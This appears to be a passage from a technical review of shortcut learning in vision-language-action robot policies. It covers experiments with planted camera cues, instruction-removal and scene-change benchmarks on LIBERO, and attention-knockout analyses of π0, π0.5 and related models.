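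The benefit of wider camera ranges is surprising because, in the earlier calculation, adding camera positions to each sub-dataset left the camera a perfect predictor of the task. This may be because wider ranges are also closer together. For example, if two ranges are centred on 20 and 60 degrees, the gap between them is 30 degrees when each extends 5 degrees either side of its centre, but only 10 when each extends 15. Xing and colleagues kept the centres and the test angles fixed, so widening the ranges made the two sets of training images more alike. It also brought the training views of each task closer to the angle of its crossed test. The camera position still identified the sub-dataset, but the difference between the two sets of views was harder to see.

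A dataset with more camera viewpoints can also produce a worse policy. In another experiment, MiniVLA learned ten tasks from two viewpoints and had some success in crossed tests. When each task had its own viewpoint, ten in all, its success fell to zero on the same bowl positions and test viewpoints. Knowing the viewpoint leaves log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the task if five tasks share each viewpoint, but none if every task has its own.

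### Linking two tasks with a third

Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot arm and two fixed cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of "place tissue bag into the plate" from the left camera and 20 of "place snack bag into the plate" from the right. Both bags were on the table throughout. After fine-tuning on these recordings, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.6 in crossed tests. It succeeded in four of 20 crossed trials (20 per cent), with ten trials for each of the two crossed combinations.

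They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and crossed success rose to 75 per cent (15 of 20 trials). An improvement this large is unlikely to be chance. But the extra recordings also enlarged the training set, and they did not test a policy trained with the same number of extra recordings from only one camera.

The new recordings included neither crossed combination. The left-camera demonstrations now covered the tissue bag and the third object, but still not the snack bag. π0 could have reproduced all its training data by picking the third object when the instruction named it and otherwise choosing the bag based on the camera. Instead, it followed the instruction for the two bags as well.

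The earlier bound helps explain why π0 started to use the instruction. In the original recordings, the camera determined the instruction. With the third object and equal numbers of recordings, each camera leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction, as long as nothing else in the scene reveals the third task. The bound does not explain why the policy also followed the instruction in combinations of camera and task it had never seen. The result is encouraging for laboratories, because filming one additional task from every camera is much less work than filming every task that way.

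### Editing the recordings

Researchers can also try to break the link between task and cue without recording anything new. Xing and colleagues used ZeroNVS, a model that generates a new view of a scene from a single image, to convert every left-camera image to the right camera's viewpoint and vice versa. After training with these additional images, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.15 and a crossed success of 55 per cent.

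Synthetic views did slightly worse than a third object, although the difference was only four successes in 20 and could easily be chance. In principle they should work better, because they supply the missing combinations directly. Flaws in the generated images may have limited the benefit. If a policy can tell synthetic images from real ones, it can still learn to associate a real image from the left with the tissue bag, and the images in a crossed test are real. Xing and colleagues mention such flaws and the computation required as obstacles to using the method on large collections.

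Another experiment swapped objects between scenes. The robot learned to put a banana on a plate from demonstrations filmed from the left with a yellow tablecloth, and to put a watermelon on a plate from demonstrations filmed from the right without one. Each demonstration included only one of the fruits. In the crossed tests, both were on the table, and the robot was told to move the fruit that had never appeared in that scene.

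A program edited the recordings, first cutting out the target object from the opening image of each demonstration. In the banana recordings, it then erased the banana, filled in the background and pasted a watermelon in its place, so that the recorded movement now fitted the watermelon. It then put the banana back elsewhere on the table as a distractor. It edited the watermelon recordings in the same way.

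On the real robot, this edit reduced π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. It broke the link between fruit and scene, but it also added a second fruit to images that had contained only one. In the original recordings, the policy never had to choose between two objects because it could go to the only fruit on the table. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to choose between two fruits, not from breaking the link with the scene.

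In a simulated version in SimplerEnv, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 242 successful episodes produced by trained policies. The episodes came from two set-ups with different robots and backgrounds. π0 took the shortcut in every crossed test without edited images, and less often with them. They reported only the shortcut score here, not task success, because accurately cutting out objects and filling in backgrounds was too difficult across such varied scenes.

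### The same data with a different backbone

The experiments above change the data, but Gerigk and colleagues kept the data fixed and compared policies. They used two LIBERO Spatial tasks, each with its own camera angle, and tested three sizes of difference between the angles. They counted a crossed test as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl position when it first closed. For the largest difference, they trained each policy three times and ran 80 crossed tests after each training run. They then developed a training remedy called task scrubbing.

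Several of the policies were versions of SmolVLA. SmolVLA-VLM has the same backbone but starts with a randomly initialised action expert, so it does not benefit from SmolVLA's earlier training on community robot recordings. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older version of the backbone. One other version uses PaliGemma, which is also π0's backbone, and another uses Qwen2.5-VL.

Gerigk and colleagues also built a task in RoboTwin, another simulator, in which a two-armed robot places a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. In training, the background was always brown for the left mat and white for the right. The table shows average percentages over three training runs for policies without the remedy. "Familiar" means the combinations of task and cue that occurred in training. The LIBERO figures are for the largest camera difference.

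| Policy | LIBERO: familiar success | LIBERO: crossed success | LIBERO: shortcut rate | RoboTwin: familiar success | RoboTwin: crossed success | RoboTwin: shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 98 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34 | 4 | 17 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 | 94 | 0 | 100 |
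| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 100 |

One policy had a shortcut rate of 0, while others trained on the same recordings had rates of about 100 per cent. A larger or generally more capable backbone did not help. The SmolVLA version with PaliGemma was the most prone to the shortcut. The version with Qwen2.5-VL also had a high shortcut rate, although Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score of these backbones on ordinary vision-language benchmarks.

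Gerigk and colleagues conclude that both the backbone and earlier robot training affect whether a policy follows the cue. The clearest evidence for robot training comes from RoboTwin, where SmolVLA and SmolVLA-VLM had shortcut rates of 0 and 100 per cent respectively, although they differ only in the initial weights of the action expert. Robot training does not always protect a policy, however, since π0 and π0.5 had far more of it and still followed the cue.

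The evidence on backbones is less clear. On LIBERO, SmolVLA-V1 had a higher shortcut rate than SmolVLA-VLM (45 against 17 per cent), but the rates varied greatly between training runs. For SmolVLA-VLM the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, which implies that one of the three runs took the shortcut about half the time and the others hardly ever. The text of the paper describes this policy as free of shortcuts. On RoboTwin both rates were 100 per cent. Comparing π0 with SmolVLA does not isolate the effect of the backbone either, because SmolVLA normally keeps its backbone and vision encoder fixed during training and the two policies learned from different robot recordings.

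SmolVLA avoided the shortcut in both simulators, but it rarely completed the task in crossed tests. On LIBERO it succeeded in 62 per cent of familiar tests and only 10 per cent of crossed tests. It never closed the gripper nearer to the wrong position, so it must have failed the other 90 per cent in some other way, such as by missing the bowl. That would not be surprising, because it had to judge the distance to a bowl it had never seen in that position from that angle.

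The RoboTwin result is harder to explain in this way. Only the background colour differed between the familiar and crossed tests. The cube and mats stayed where they were, so the movement from training would still have worked, yet SmolVLA's success fell from 98 to 5 per cent. Its movements evidently depended on the background, even though it did not use the background to choose its task. A policy with a shortcut rate of zero may therefore still depend on the cue.

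SmolVLA can also learn shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues trained it on a real two-armed robot to place a purple cup on the left target and a green cup on the right. When they swapped the colours, it succeeded in 77.5 per cent of trials and never took the shortcut. They then trained it on recordings in which a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. With both cues swapped, its success rate fell to 47.5 per cent and its shortcut rate rose to 27.5 per cent. SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate rose from 17.5 per cent with the colour cue alone to 100 per cent with both cues. Each figure comes from a single training run and 40 tests with the cues swapped. The results suggest that a policy's resistance to shortcuts depends on how conspicuous the cue is, so a ranking of policies by their response to one cue may not hold for another.

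### How far the results apply to real collections

Experiments with planted cues resemble a common way of using VLAs. A laboratory that fine-tunes π0 on two tasks and happens to move the camera between recording sessions has unintentionally created the same conditions. The experiments provide direct evidence about such small datasets, both in simulation and on real robots.

In most of these experiments the cue matched the task without exception, whereas in a large mixed collection of recordings a camera angle may only make some tasks more likely than others. Neither group varied the share of exceptions, for instance by using the "wrong" camera in 1 or 10 per cent of recordings, so the experiments cannot show how many exceptions are enough to stop a policy relying on the cue. Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only pairs of tasks. A single visible difference is enough to choose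 between two tasks, but among hundreds a cue may rule out most and still leave several that only the instruction can distinguish.

Some evidence suggests that policies also learn shortcuts nobody planted. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in SimplerEnv and told them to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from the BridgeData recordings. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in the recordings made for Google's RT-1 robot policy. This is what one would expect if the policies had learned to recognise which laboratory a scene came from. But the test covered only one pair of tasks, and the two sets of recordings differ in robot, camera, background and objects, any of which could have been the cue.

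Xing and colleagues also point out that the developers of π0.5 and of Gemini Robotics, Google's VLA, largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data in which they fixed some factors and deliberately varied others. They take the success of these models as support for their account. But the developers may have had other reasons for these choices, and the models differ from earlier ones in many ways besides their data. After Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks with a planted cue, the policy followed the camera in every crossed test, despite any benefit from its more carefully collected data.

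## Tests that change the instruction or the scene of a trained policy

Experiments with planted cues show what policies can learn from small, deliberately biased datasets. Researchers test what existing policies have learned from ordinary recordings by changing the inputs without retraining the network. They delete the instruction, ask for a different task in a familiar scene, or rearrange the objects.

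### Removing the instruction

The policies that Lian and colleagues trained on images alone show how many familiar tasks a policy can complete without instructions, but not whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instruction only at test time from three policies trained with instructions. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, is a later version of OpenVLA that predicts a chunk of continuous actions in one pass.

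The table gives percentage success rates without an instruction, with the normal score in brackets. The first row repeats Lian and colleagues' figures for comparison.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on images alone | 90.2 (97.8) | 99.6 (98.8) | 86.0 (92.0) | 9.8 (97.4) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 (97.6) | 98.2 (98.4) | 85.0 (94.5) | 10.0 (97.9) |
| π0.5 | 68.2 (98.8) | 56.6 (98.2) | 71.6 (92.4) | 10.2 (98.0) |
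| π0 | 28.0 (96.8) | 26.8 (98.8) | 15.6 (85.2) | 3.4 (95.8) |

When given no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performed much like a policy trained without instructions. π0's success rate fell by more than half, even where the scene was enough to identify the task. This drop does not show that π0 grounds its instructions, because a policy that uses the words only to recall a location would also need them. An empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, and that alone may disrupt the policy.

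A high score without instructions is not conclusive either, since a policy might rely on the scene only when it has no instruction. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials with no instruction and 50 in which the instruction named a different object from the one in the training task. With no instruction, the grasps centred on the training object. With the new instruction, they spread over both objects. The instruction therefore had some influence, but often not enough to change the robot's choice.

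### New instructions in familiar scenes

LIBERO's tests cannot reveal shortcut learning. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test repeats a training task with the same instruction, objects, background and goal, and shifts the objects only slightly. Several newer benchmarks keep the scenes and change the instruction.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. The requested object is either one that was only part of the background in training or one that the policy has never seen. The researchers recorded how often the robot completed the requested task and how often it completed the scene's original task. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4 per cent of trials and the original task in 78.6 per cent. The rates were 13.2 and 60.9 per cent for π0.5, and 9.6 and 45.0 per cent for π0.

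The researchers also removed the original task's object from 15 of the scenes. The share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, averaged over the three policies, and success rose from 20 to 40 per cent. They conclude that the familiar object attracts the arm. Some of the increase may come from having one fewer object to pick up by mistake, but the policies were evidently better able to carry out the new requests than their first scores suggested.

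In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tried to find out which part of an instruction policies neglect. They wrote 59 new tasks for unchanged LIBERO scenes and classified each by what it changed in an original instruction. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8 per cent of trials on the original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3 per cent when the instruction named a different object, 31.7 per cent when it changed what to do with a drawer, and 11.0 per cent when it used position to specify a different one of several similar objects. When only the destination changed, π0.5 failed in all 260 trials.

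Hou and Zhao infer that π0.5 ignores the destination more than any other part of the instruction. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest this is not always true. They asked π0.5 to put the wine bottle on the plate, a combination absent from the Goal suite's ten tasks, and it succeeded in 62 per cent of 50 trials. When they asked it to put the cream cheese on the rack, it went to the cream cheese every time but never completed the task. "Put the wine bottle on the plate" also changes the object in one trained instruction and the destination in another, so a failure could be classified under either the object or the destination.

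Most LIBERO scenes give a policy little reason to use the instruction in training. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) therefore changes the training scenes as well as the tests. The paper calculates H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the task that remains given an image of the starting scene. It is 0.88 bits for the four LIBERO suites together, nearly all of it from the Goal suite. RoboFollow reaches 3.78 bits because its 75 tasks share six starting set-ups.

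Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each task. Their intent score measures whether the policy chose the right object, destination or movement, even if it then carried out the task badly. The table shows this score as a percentage, averaged over RoboFollow's four families of scenes.

| Instruction | Object positions | π0.5 | π0 | π0.5 with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
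| As in training | As in training | 92 | 94 | 15 |
| As in training | Swapped | 56 | 43 | 8 |
| New combination of known terms | As in training | 39 | 27 | 14 |
| New combination of known terms | Changed | 36 | 30 | 12 |

On familiar tasks, π0.5 scored 92 with the instruction and 15 without it, so it had learned to use the words. Scenes with many tasks appear to have prevented the scene shortcut, as the bound would suggest, but they did not prevent other failures. In scenes where instructions identify objects by relations such as "to the left of", π0's score fell from 98.2 to 0 after the swap. Choosing objects at random would have produced some correct choices, so π0 was probably returning to remembered positions. This also fits the theory, because a policy gains nothing from locating an object that never moves.

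But π0 does not always fail in this way. In scenes whose objects differed in colour, size and shape, it completed 66 per cent of tasks after the swap. In a small test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions it had been trained on and in 6 of 40 with new ones. Guo and colleagues caution that the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning is a weaker test, since a policy that ignores instructions altogether will pass. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) includes rewording among seven kinds of change to LIBERO. According to *See What Matters* (2026), language models rewrote the instructions, for example by adding distracting context. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the VLA ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.8 per cent of standard LIBERO trials and 83.9 per cent of trials with reworded instructions. Hou and Zhao interpret modest losses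 of this kind as a sign that policies do not attend to language, but a policy that disregarded the words completely should have lost nothing. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues describe policies as severely sensitive to rewording, but in their results section they describe them as apparently stable.

### Changes to the scene

The other changes in LIBERO-Plus affect the camera, the arm's starting pose, lighting, background, image quality and object layout. Most of these are nuisance changes in Chen and colleagues' terms, because the arm still has to go to the same place. Only the layout variants can make a remembered destination wrong, and *DIVA* (2026) explains that some of these move the requested object while others only add distracting objects. Layout variants make up 1,525 of the 10,030, or about 15 per cent, so the overall LIBERO-Plus score provides little evidence about either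 shortcut.

ABot-M0 succeeded in about 95 per cent of trials with new lighting and 94 per cent with new backgrounds, but only 66 per cent with new camera views and 61 per cent with new starting poses. *RoboSeed* warns against drawing causal conclusions from such differences, because the kinds of change are not equally severe. LIBERO-Plus sorts its variants into five levels of difficulty by how many of four existing models completed each one, so a variant's level reflects those models' weaknesses and not the size of the change.

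The Position condition of LIBERO-PRO is a more direct test. It keeps the instruction but moves the requested object, which in the Object suite means swapping it with another object. OpenVLA-OFT reached the requested object in 87.7 per cent of the LIBERO-Plus layout trials that Zhang and colleagues ran, but in 0.2 per cent of Position trials in the Object suite. For π0.5 the figures were 94.5 and 22.0 per cent. A policy can thus do well on "layout changes" and still almost always fail to reach an object that has moved.

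Zhou and colleagues report that a policy told to pick up the salad dressing took a tin of soup that stood in the dressing's place. When they removed the salad dressing and put nothing there, the gripper closed on air. These episodes show that the policy did not check what it was grasping, but not why it went to that place, since either the familiar scene or the words "salad dressing" could have led it there.

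### Where six policies send the gripper

Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with five scenes from the Object suite. In the recordings of its own task, each object stands in one fixed position, its training place, but it may stand elsewhere as clutter in another task's scene. If a tester requests such an object and leaves the scene unchanged, the gripper could go to any of three places. Going to the original task's target corresponds to the scene shortcut, going to the requested object's training place corresponds to the instruction shortcut, and going to the requested object's current position corresponds to successful grounding. The researchers recorded where the gripper first closed.

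Two of the six policies have not been described yet. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that generates actions as tokens, and TurboVLA is a small model designed for speed. The percentages in the table are out of 200 episodes per test, or 100 for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA. The remaining episodes ended elsewhere.

| Policy | Object moved: closed on it | Object moved: closed at its training place | New request: closed at the scene's original place | New request: closed at the requested object's training place | New request: closed on the requested object |
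|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

The first five policies behaved almost identically when only the object moved, but differed when given the new request. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the object named in the instruction used to be, although a different object was now there.

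π0.5 was the only policy that ever reached the moved object, in 42 of 200 episodes. In 14 of these, the object had landed on a place that another task used in training, so the arm may have gone there out of habit. Zhang and colleagues later blocked attention between parts of the network to find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded.

This division matches the results of deleting the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, which follows the scene, succeeded almost as often without an instruction, while π0, which follows the words, lost most of its success. π0.5 falls between them in both tests.

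The division may reflect training data rather than architecture. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA in this test had been fine-tuned only on the Object suite, where the scene always identifies the task. The π models had been trained on all the suites, including Goal, where they needed the instruction. But another of Zhang and colleagues' tests suggests that training data does not fully explain OpenVLA-OFT's result. They gave a version trained on all four suites a new request for alphabet soup in an Object scene, and it never reached the soup. π0 and π0.5 reached it in every episode, evidently because the soup stood where it had in training.

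A policy can take a shortcut in one test and not in another. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments with two tasks and a planted camera cue, π0 and π0.5 followed the cue almost every time, while SmolVLA never did. In the LIBERO scenes, SmolVLA usually followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction. The cues and the fine-tuning data differed between the two tests, and either difference could have reversed the pattern.

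The distance an object moves also affects whether a policy reaches it. In the Goal suite, Zhang and colleagues placed three objects at new positions and left their old places empty. π0.5 reached all the objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55 per cent of those that had moved 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24 per cent of those that had moved farther. π0 reached 42.5 per cent of the nearest group and none of the others. A policy may therefore head for a position learned in training and use the camera to correct its course when the object is close by. In a test with small displacements, that policy would appear to have located the object from the start.

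### What the scores can hide

The two shortcuts are easy to confuse in the Object suite because the requested object always stood in one of only two places across all ten tasks. The object named in a new request therefore often stood in the same place during training as the scene's original object, and both shortcuts then lead the arm to the original object. Fang and colleagues count such a grasp as following the scene. In their Object tasks, π0's gripper touched the original object in 59.4 per cent of trials. In Zhang and colleagues' 200 episodes, where the two objects' training places always differed, π0 never went to the original object's place. The shared places may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results.

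Fixed positions can also make a shortcut look like success. In LIBERO-PRO's Task condition, the scene is unchanged but the instruction names a different object. In the Object suite, π0 succeeded in 94 per cent of the trials that asked for the alphabet soup and in none of the trials of the other nine tasks. Its average of 9.4 per cent is therefore due entirely to one favourable position, not to a weak general ability to follow new instructions.

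Measuring only whole-task success can exaggerate the role of shortcuts. After Zhang and colleagues moved the bowls in the Spatial suite, π0 reached the requested bowl in 90 per cent of episodes but completed the task in only 8.4 per cent. SmolVLA reached it in 88.8 per cent and never completed the task. Most failures must therefore have come after the arm reached the bowl. On six of the 20 Position tasks across the Goal and Spatial suites, every policy failed every trial, but π0.5 reached the requested object in at least 60 per cent of trials on five of those six. Failures on these tasks lower every policy's average success without showing whether it can find the object.

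The reach rate counts only the first time the gripper closes, so it misses a policy that makes a mistake and recovers. When the bowl in the Goal suite had moved 22.5 centimetres, π0.5 reached it first in 20 per cent of trials but completed the task in 50 per cent. Fang and colleagues use a more lenient measure, which counts any contact with the requested object. For π0.5 on the same 15 LIBERO-CF tasks, they report contact in 39.3 per cent of trials, while Zhang and colleagues report a reach rate of 30.3 per cent. The two groups' success rates were almost identical, so the different measures probably account for most of the gap. Reaching the right object also does not show that the robot will take it to the right destination.

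Some failures have causes other than shortcuts. Five of those 15 tasks ask for the ramekin, a small dish, and π0.5 reached it in at most 2 per cent of trials on any of them. It reached the cookie box in 90 and 100 per cent of trials on two other tasks, although the ramekin and the cookie box had both served only as landmarks in training. A general tendency to repeat the scene's original task cannot explain that difference, but difficulty recognising the ramekin might. Guo and colleagues asked π0.5's fine-tuned backbone 20 questions about the objects in a scene, and it answered only three correctly. A policy that cannot tell which object an instruction refers to may go to a familiar place for lack of better information.

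Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from simulation, and most of it from policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, whose recordings keep each requested object in almost the same position. Fine-tuning on such data often produces both shortcuts, but the evidence does not establish how often the same models would use them if trained on recordings in which the objects' positions vary.

### Elapsed time as a cue

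Policies with a memory of earlier images can take a shortcut that none of these tests would detect. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a version of π0.5 that stores 32 images from evenly spaced moments of the episode, each with a time stamp. In one simulated task, the robot must pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Demonstrators work at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone correctly predicts the number of completed repetitions 89 per cent of the time. When Zhang and An made the robot pause twice for five seconds, its successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and almost all the failures came from pressing the button too early. When they kept the same pauses out of the memory, the robot succeeded nearly as often as normal, so the interruption itself was not the problem. Making the time stamps run 1.5 times as fast, without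 any pause, also caused early presses and reduced successes to 18. A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 episodes with pauses, because images of the idle robot took up space in its memory.

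## Interventions inside trained policies

A robot that goes to the wrong object may have failed in one of three ways. Its network may have lost the link between the requested name and the object in the image, kept the link but not used it to control the arm, or used it but let something else override it. These failures can't be told apart by watching the robot, so researchers also measure and alter the network's internal states.

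### A measure of shortcuts that needs no robot

Gerigk and colleagues devised a way to estimate how strongly a policy follows a planted cue without running an episode. Their action margin uses the states of the action tokens in the final layer, just before the network turns them into movements. For each of the two familiar combinations of task and cue, they average these states over the first images of the training recordings. They then give the policy a crossed input x and compare the resulting state h with both averages:

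m(x) = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the average for the combination with the same instructed task as x, c_cue is the average for the combination with the same cue, and ‖ ‖ denotes distance. The margin is −1 if h equals c_task and +1 if h equals c_cue.

In the laboratory with the cup and spoon, a crossed input is "push the spoon" with the camera on the left. Suppose the spoon and cup averages are 10 units apart, and this input produces a state 8 units from the spoon average and 4 from the cup average. The margin is (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4, so the policy is closer to lifting the cup.

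Gerigk and colleagues calculated the margin for seven policies at three sizes of camera difference. Over these 21 cases, the margin's rank correlation with the shortcut rate (Kendall's tau) was 0.83. Ignoring ties, the case with the higher margin also had the higher shortcut rate in about 92 per cent of pairs. The 21 cases are not independent, because each policy appears three times. A strong correlation is also unsurprising, since final-layer states largely determine the first movement. The margin is useful for choosing between policies, but it does not show where in the network the shortcut arises.

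### Where the cue enters

Gerigk and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops the action tokens at one layer from attending to one source of information, such as the image tokens, and rescales the remaining attention weights. They then subtracted the new margin from the original one. If the margin is 0.4 normally and 0.1 with the images blocked at layer 2, the difference is +0.3, so attention to the images at that layer moves the policy towards the cue. A negative difference means the blocked source was moving the policy towards the instructed task.

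In all three policies tested, π0, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 (the version with an older backbone), images moved the action states towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, attention to the instruction then largely reversed this movement. In the policies more prone to shortcuts, this correction was weak, or later layers moved the states further towards the cue.

This suggests that a robust policy may register the cue and then correct for it. But the method treats all information from image tokens as visual, though some of it may have come from the instruction. It also measures only the start of an episode. In one experiment, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to images during training until the instruction accounted for over 90 per cent of the combined influence of instruction and cue on the action states. π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of crossed tests.

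### Whether a name still picks out its object

Zhang and colleagues looked for the link between an object's name and the object in policies with no planted cue. They moved an object and measured the attention from the tokens of its name to the image patches that now showed it. A value of 1 means that these patches received as much attention as an average patch.

π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same backbone, PaliGemma, so the researchers could compare three stages of training. In PaliGemma itself, attention from the name to the moved object was well above the image average. After training on large robot collections, it was still at a similar level in π0.5 but had fallen below average in π0 and π0-FAST. The developers then fine-tuned all three on the same LIBERO recordings. Averaged over nine objects, the final values were 6.4 for π0.5, 1.2 for π0-FAST and 0.8 for π0.

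The difference therefore arose before LIBERO fine-tuning. π0.5's broader training data may have preserved the link, but the comparison does not test this because the models differ in other ways too.

When the researchers named a different object in the scene, π0.5's value for the same patches fell from 6.4 to 1.3, so its high attention did not simply reflect a conspicuous object. OpenVLA-OFT's value hardly changed, from 1.5 to 1.4, so its slight preference for the object had little to do with the name.

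Even in π0.5, the link between an object's name and attention to that object does not hold for every object. The names "alphabet soup", "butter", "chocolate pudding" and "orange juice" each drew more attention to their object than any other object's name did. "BBQ sauce" did not do so in any of the ten images tested.

### Closing one pathway at a time

π0.5 usually sends the gripper to the old position of a moved object, although in most cases the name still picks out the new one. To find out whether this information influences the arm at all, Zhang and colleagues closed the grounding pathway, which runs through the image tokens, and the direct pathway separately. Each cut applied to every layer, and the images and instruction stayed the same.

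The table shows the results for 200 episodes in which the requested object had swapped places with another.

| Pathway closed in π0.5 | Reached the moved object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

Without the grounding pathway, the arm never reached the moved object, so the policy had been using the link between name and object. The arm reached the object more than twice as often without the direct pathway as it did with both pathways intact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the direct pathway carries an instruction shortcut that often overrides grounding.

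The count of 64 reaches understates the improvement because the researchers counted no reaches in two of the five tasks, where the object's position matched another task's training position, but kept those episodes in the total. Among the 120 episodes where a reach could count, the rate rose from 24 to 53 per cent. Task completion was counted in all five tasks, which is why there can be more completions (81) than reaches (64).

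The same cut made almost no difference when the objects were in their usual places. The arm reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes, compared with 200 when both pathways were open. In a separate run of 250 such episodes, it reached the object 249 times without the direct pathway and 213 times without the grounding pathway. Either pathway is usually enough in a familiar scene, so success there does not show which one the policy relies on.

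Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct pathway carries by giving the image tokens one instruction and the action tokens another. In a scene where the orange juice had moved, the image tokens received the request for orange juice. When the action tokens received a request for a second object, the gripper went to that object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes. It never went there when the action tokens received the orange juice request or no instruction. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper went to the second object's training place all 50 times if the action tokens received the request for that object, and 30 times if they received no instruction either. The direct pathway can therefore carry a destination learned in training, but the orange juice request did not have the same effect in this scene, and the experiment covered only two tasks.

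The two pathways do not completely separate grounding from shortcuts. With both closed, no information from the instruction reached the action tokens, yet the gripper still went to the requested object's training place in 86 episodes and to the suite's other training place in 74. The images alone can therefore cause the policy to move the arm to training places. Closing the grounding pathway also did not increase the number of episodes in which the gripper went to the requested object's training place, although it should have if the two pathways simply competed.

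π0 gave a different result. Closing its direct pathway had no effect, and the gripper went to the object's training place in 198 of 200 episodes, compared with 197 before. Closing the route through the image tokens reduced this to 126. In π0, the instruction shortcut therefore seems to run mainly through the image tokens, the route that carries grounding in π0.5. An architecture that blocks direct access to the instruction would not necessarily remove the shortcut.

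These results suggest that π0 has lost the link between names and objects. In π0.5, the link usually survives and influences the arm but is often overridden, though it seems to be missing for the BBQ sauce.

### The same cuts on ordinary tasks

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked similar connections in π0.5 and OpenVLA while the policies performed the original LIBERO tasks. One of their cuts is broader than Zhang and colleagues' grounding cut because it blocks information between images and text in both directions, so the instruction tokens also receive nothing from the images. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 200 episodes for each suite.

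| Policy | Connections blocked | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| π0.5 | Text to actions | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 | 96.5 |
| π0.5 | Between images and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| π0.5 | Both of the above | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 | 10.5 |
| π0.5 | Images to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 74.5 |
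| OpenVLA | Text to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Images to actions | 44.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 | 16.0 |

On the Object suite, π0.5 barely needed direct access to the text, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' 199 out of 200. On Goal, where a policy needs the instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 96.5 per cent of trials without direct access to the text but in only 11.5 per cent when images and text could not exchange information. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on the route from images to actions and that this limits the role of language, but the Goal results suggest that the instruction was essential and reached the actions through the image tokens.

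A drop in success after a cut is hard to interpret, as the Long results show. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success from 93.5 per cent to zero. Also blocking the text's direct route to the actions raised success to 71.5 per cent, although the policy then had even less information. Missing information alone therefore cannot explain the complete failure. The first cut probably produced text states unlike any in training, which disrupted the actions until the second cut blocked their route. With both cuts, π0.5's scores on Spatial, Long and Goal were within about two points of those Fang and colleagues obtained by deleting the instruction.

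The 39 per cent on Long without direct access to text is also misleading. When Shi and colleagues blocked only the words of the instruction, success fell by an average of 1.3 points across the four suites. Most of the larger drop therefore seems to come from blocking the marker that opens the text and the line break that ends it.

OpenVLA's complete failure without text is consistent with its design. Its image tokens come before the text and can attend only to earlier tokens, so they cannot carry information from the instruction. But the blocked text included the fixed question that surrounds every instruction, so this result does not show how much the task description itself matters.

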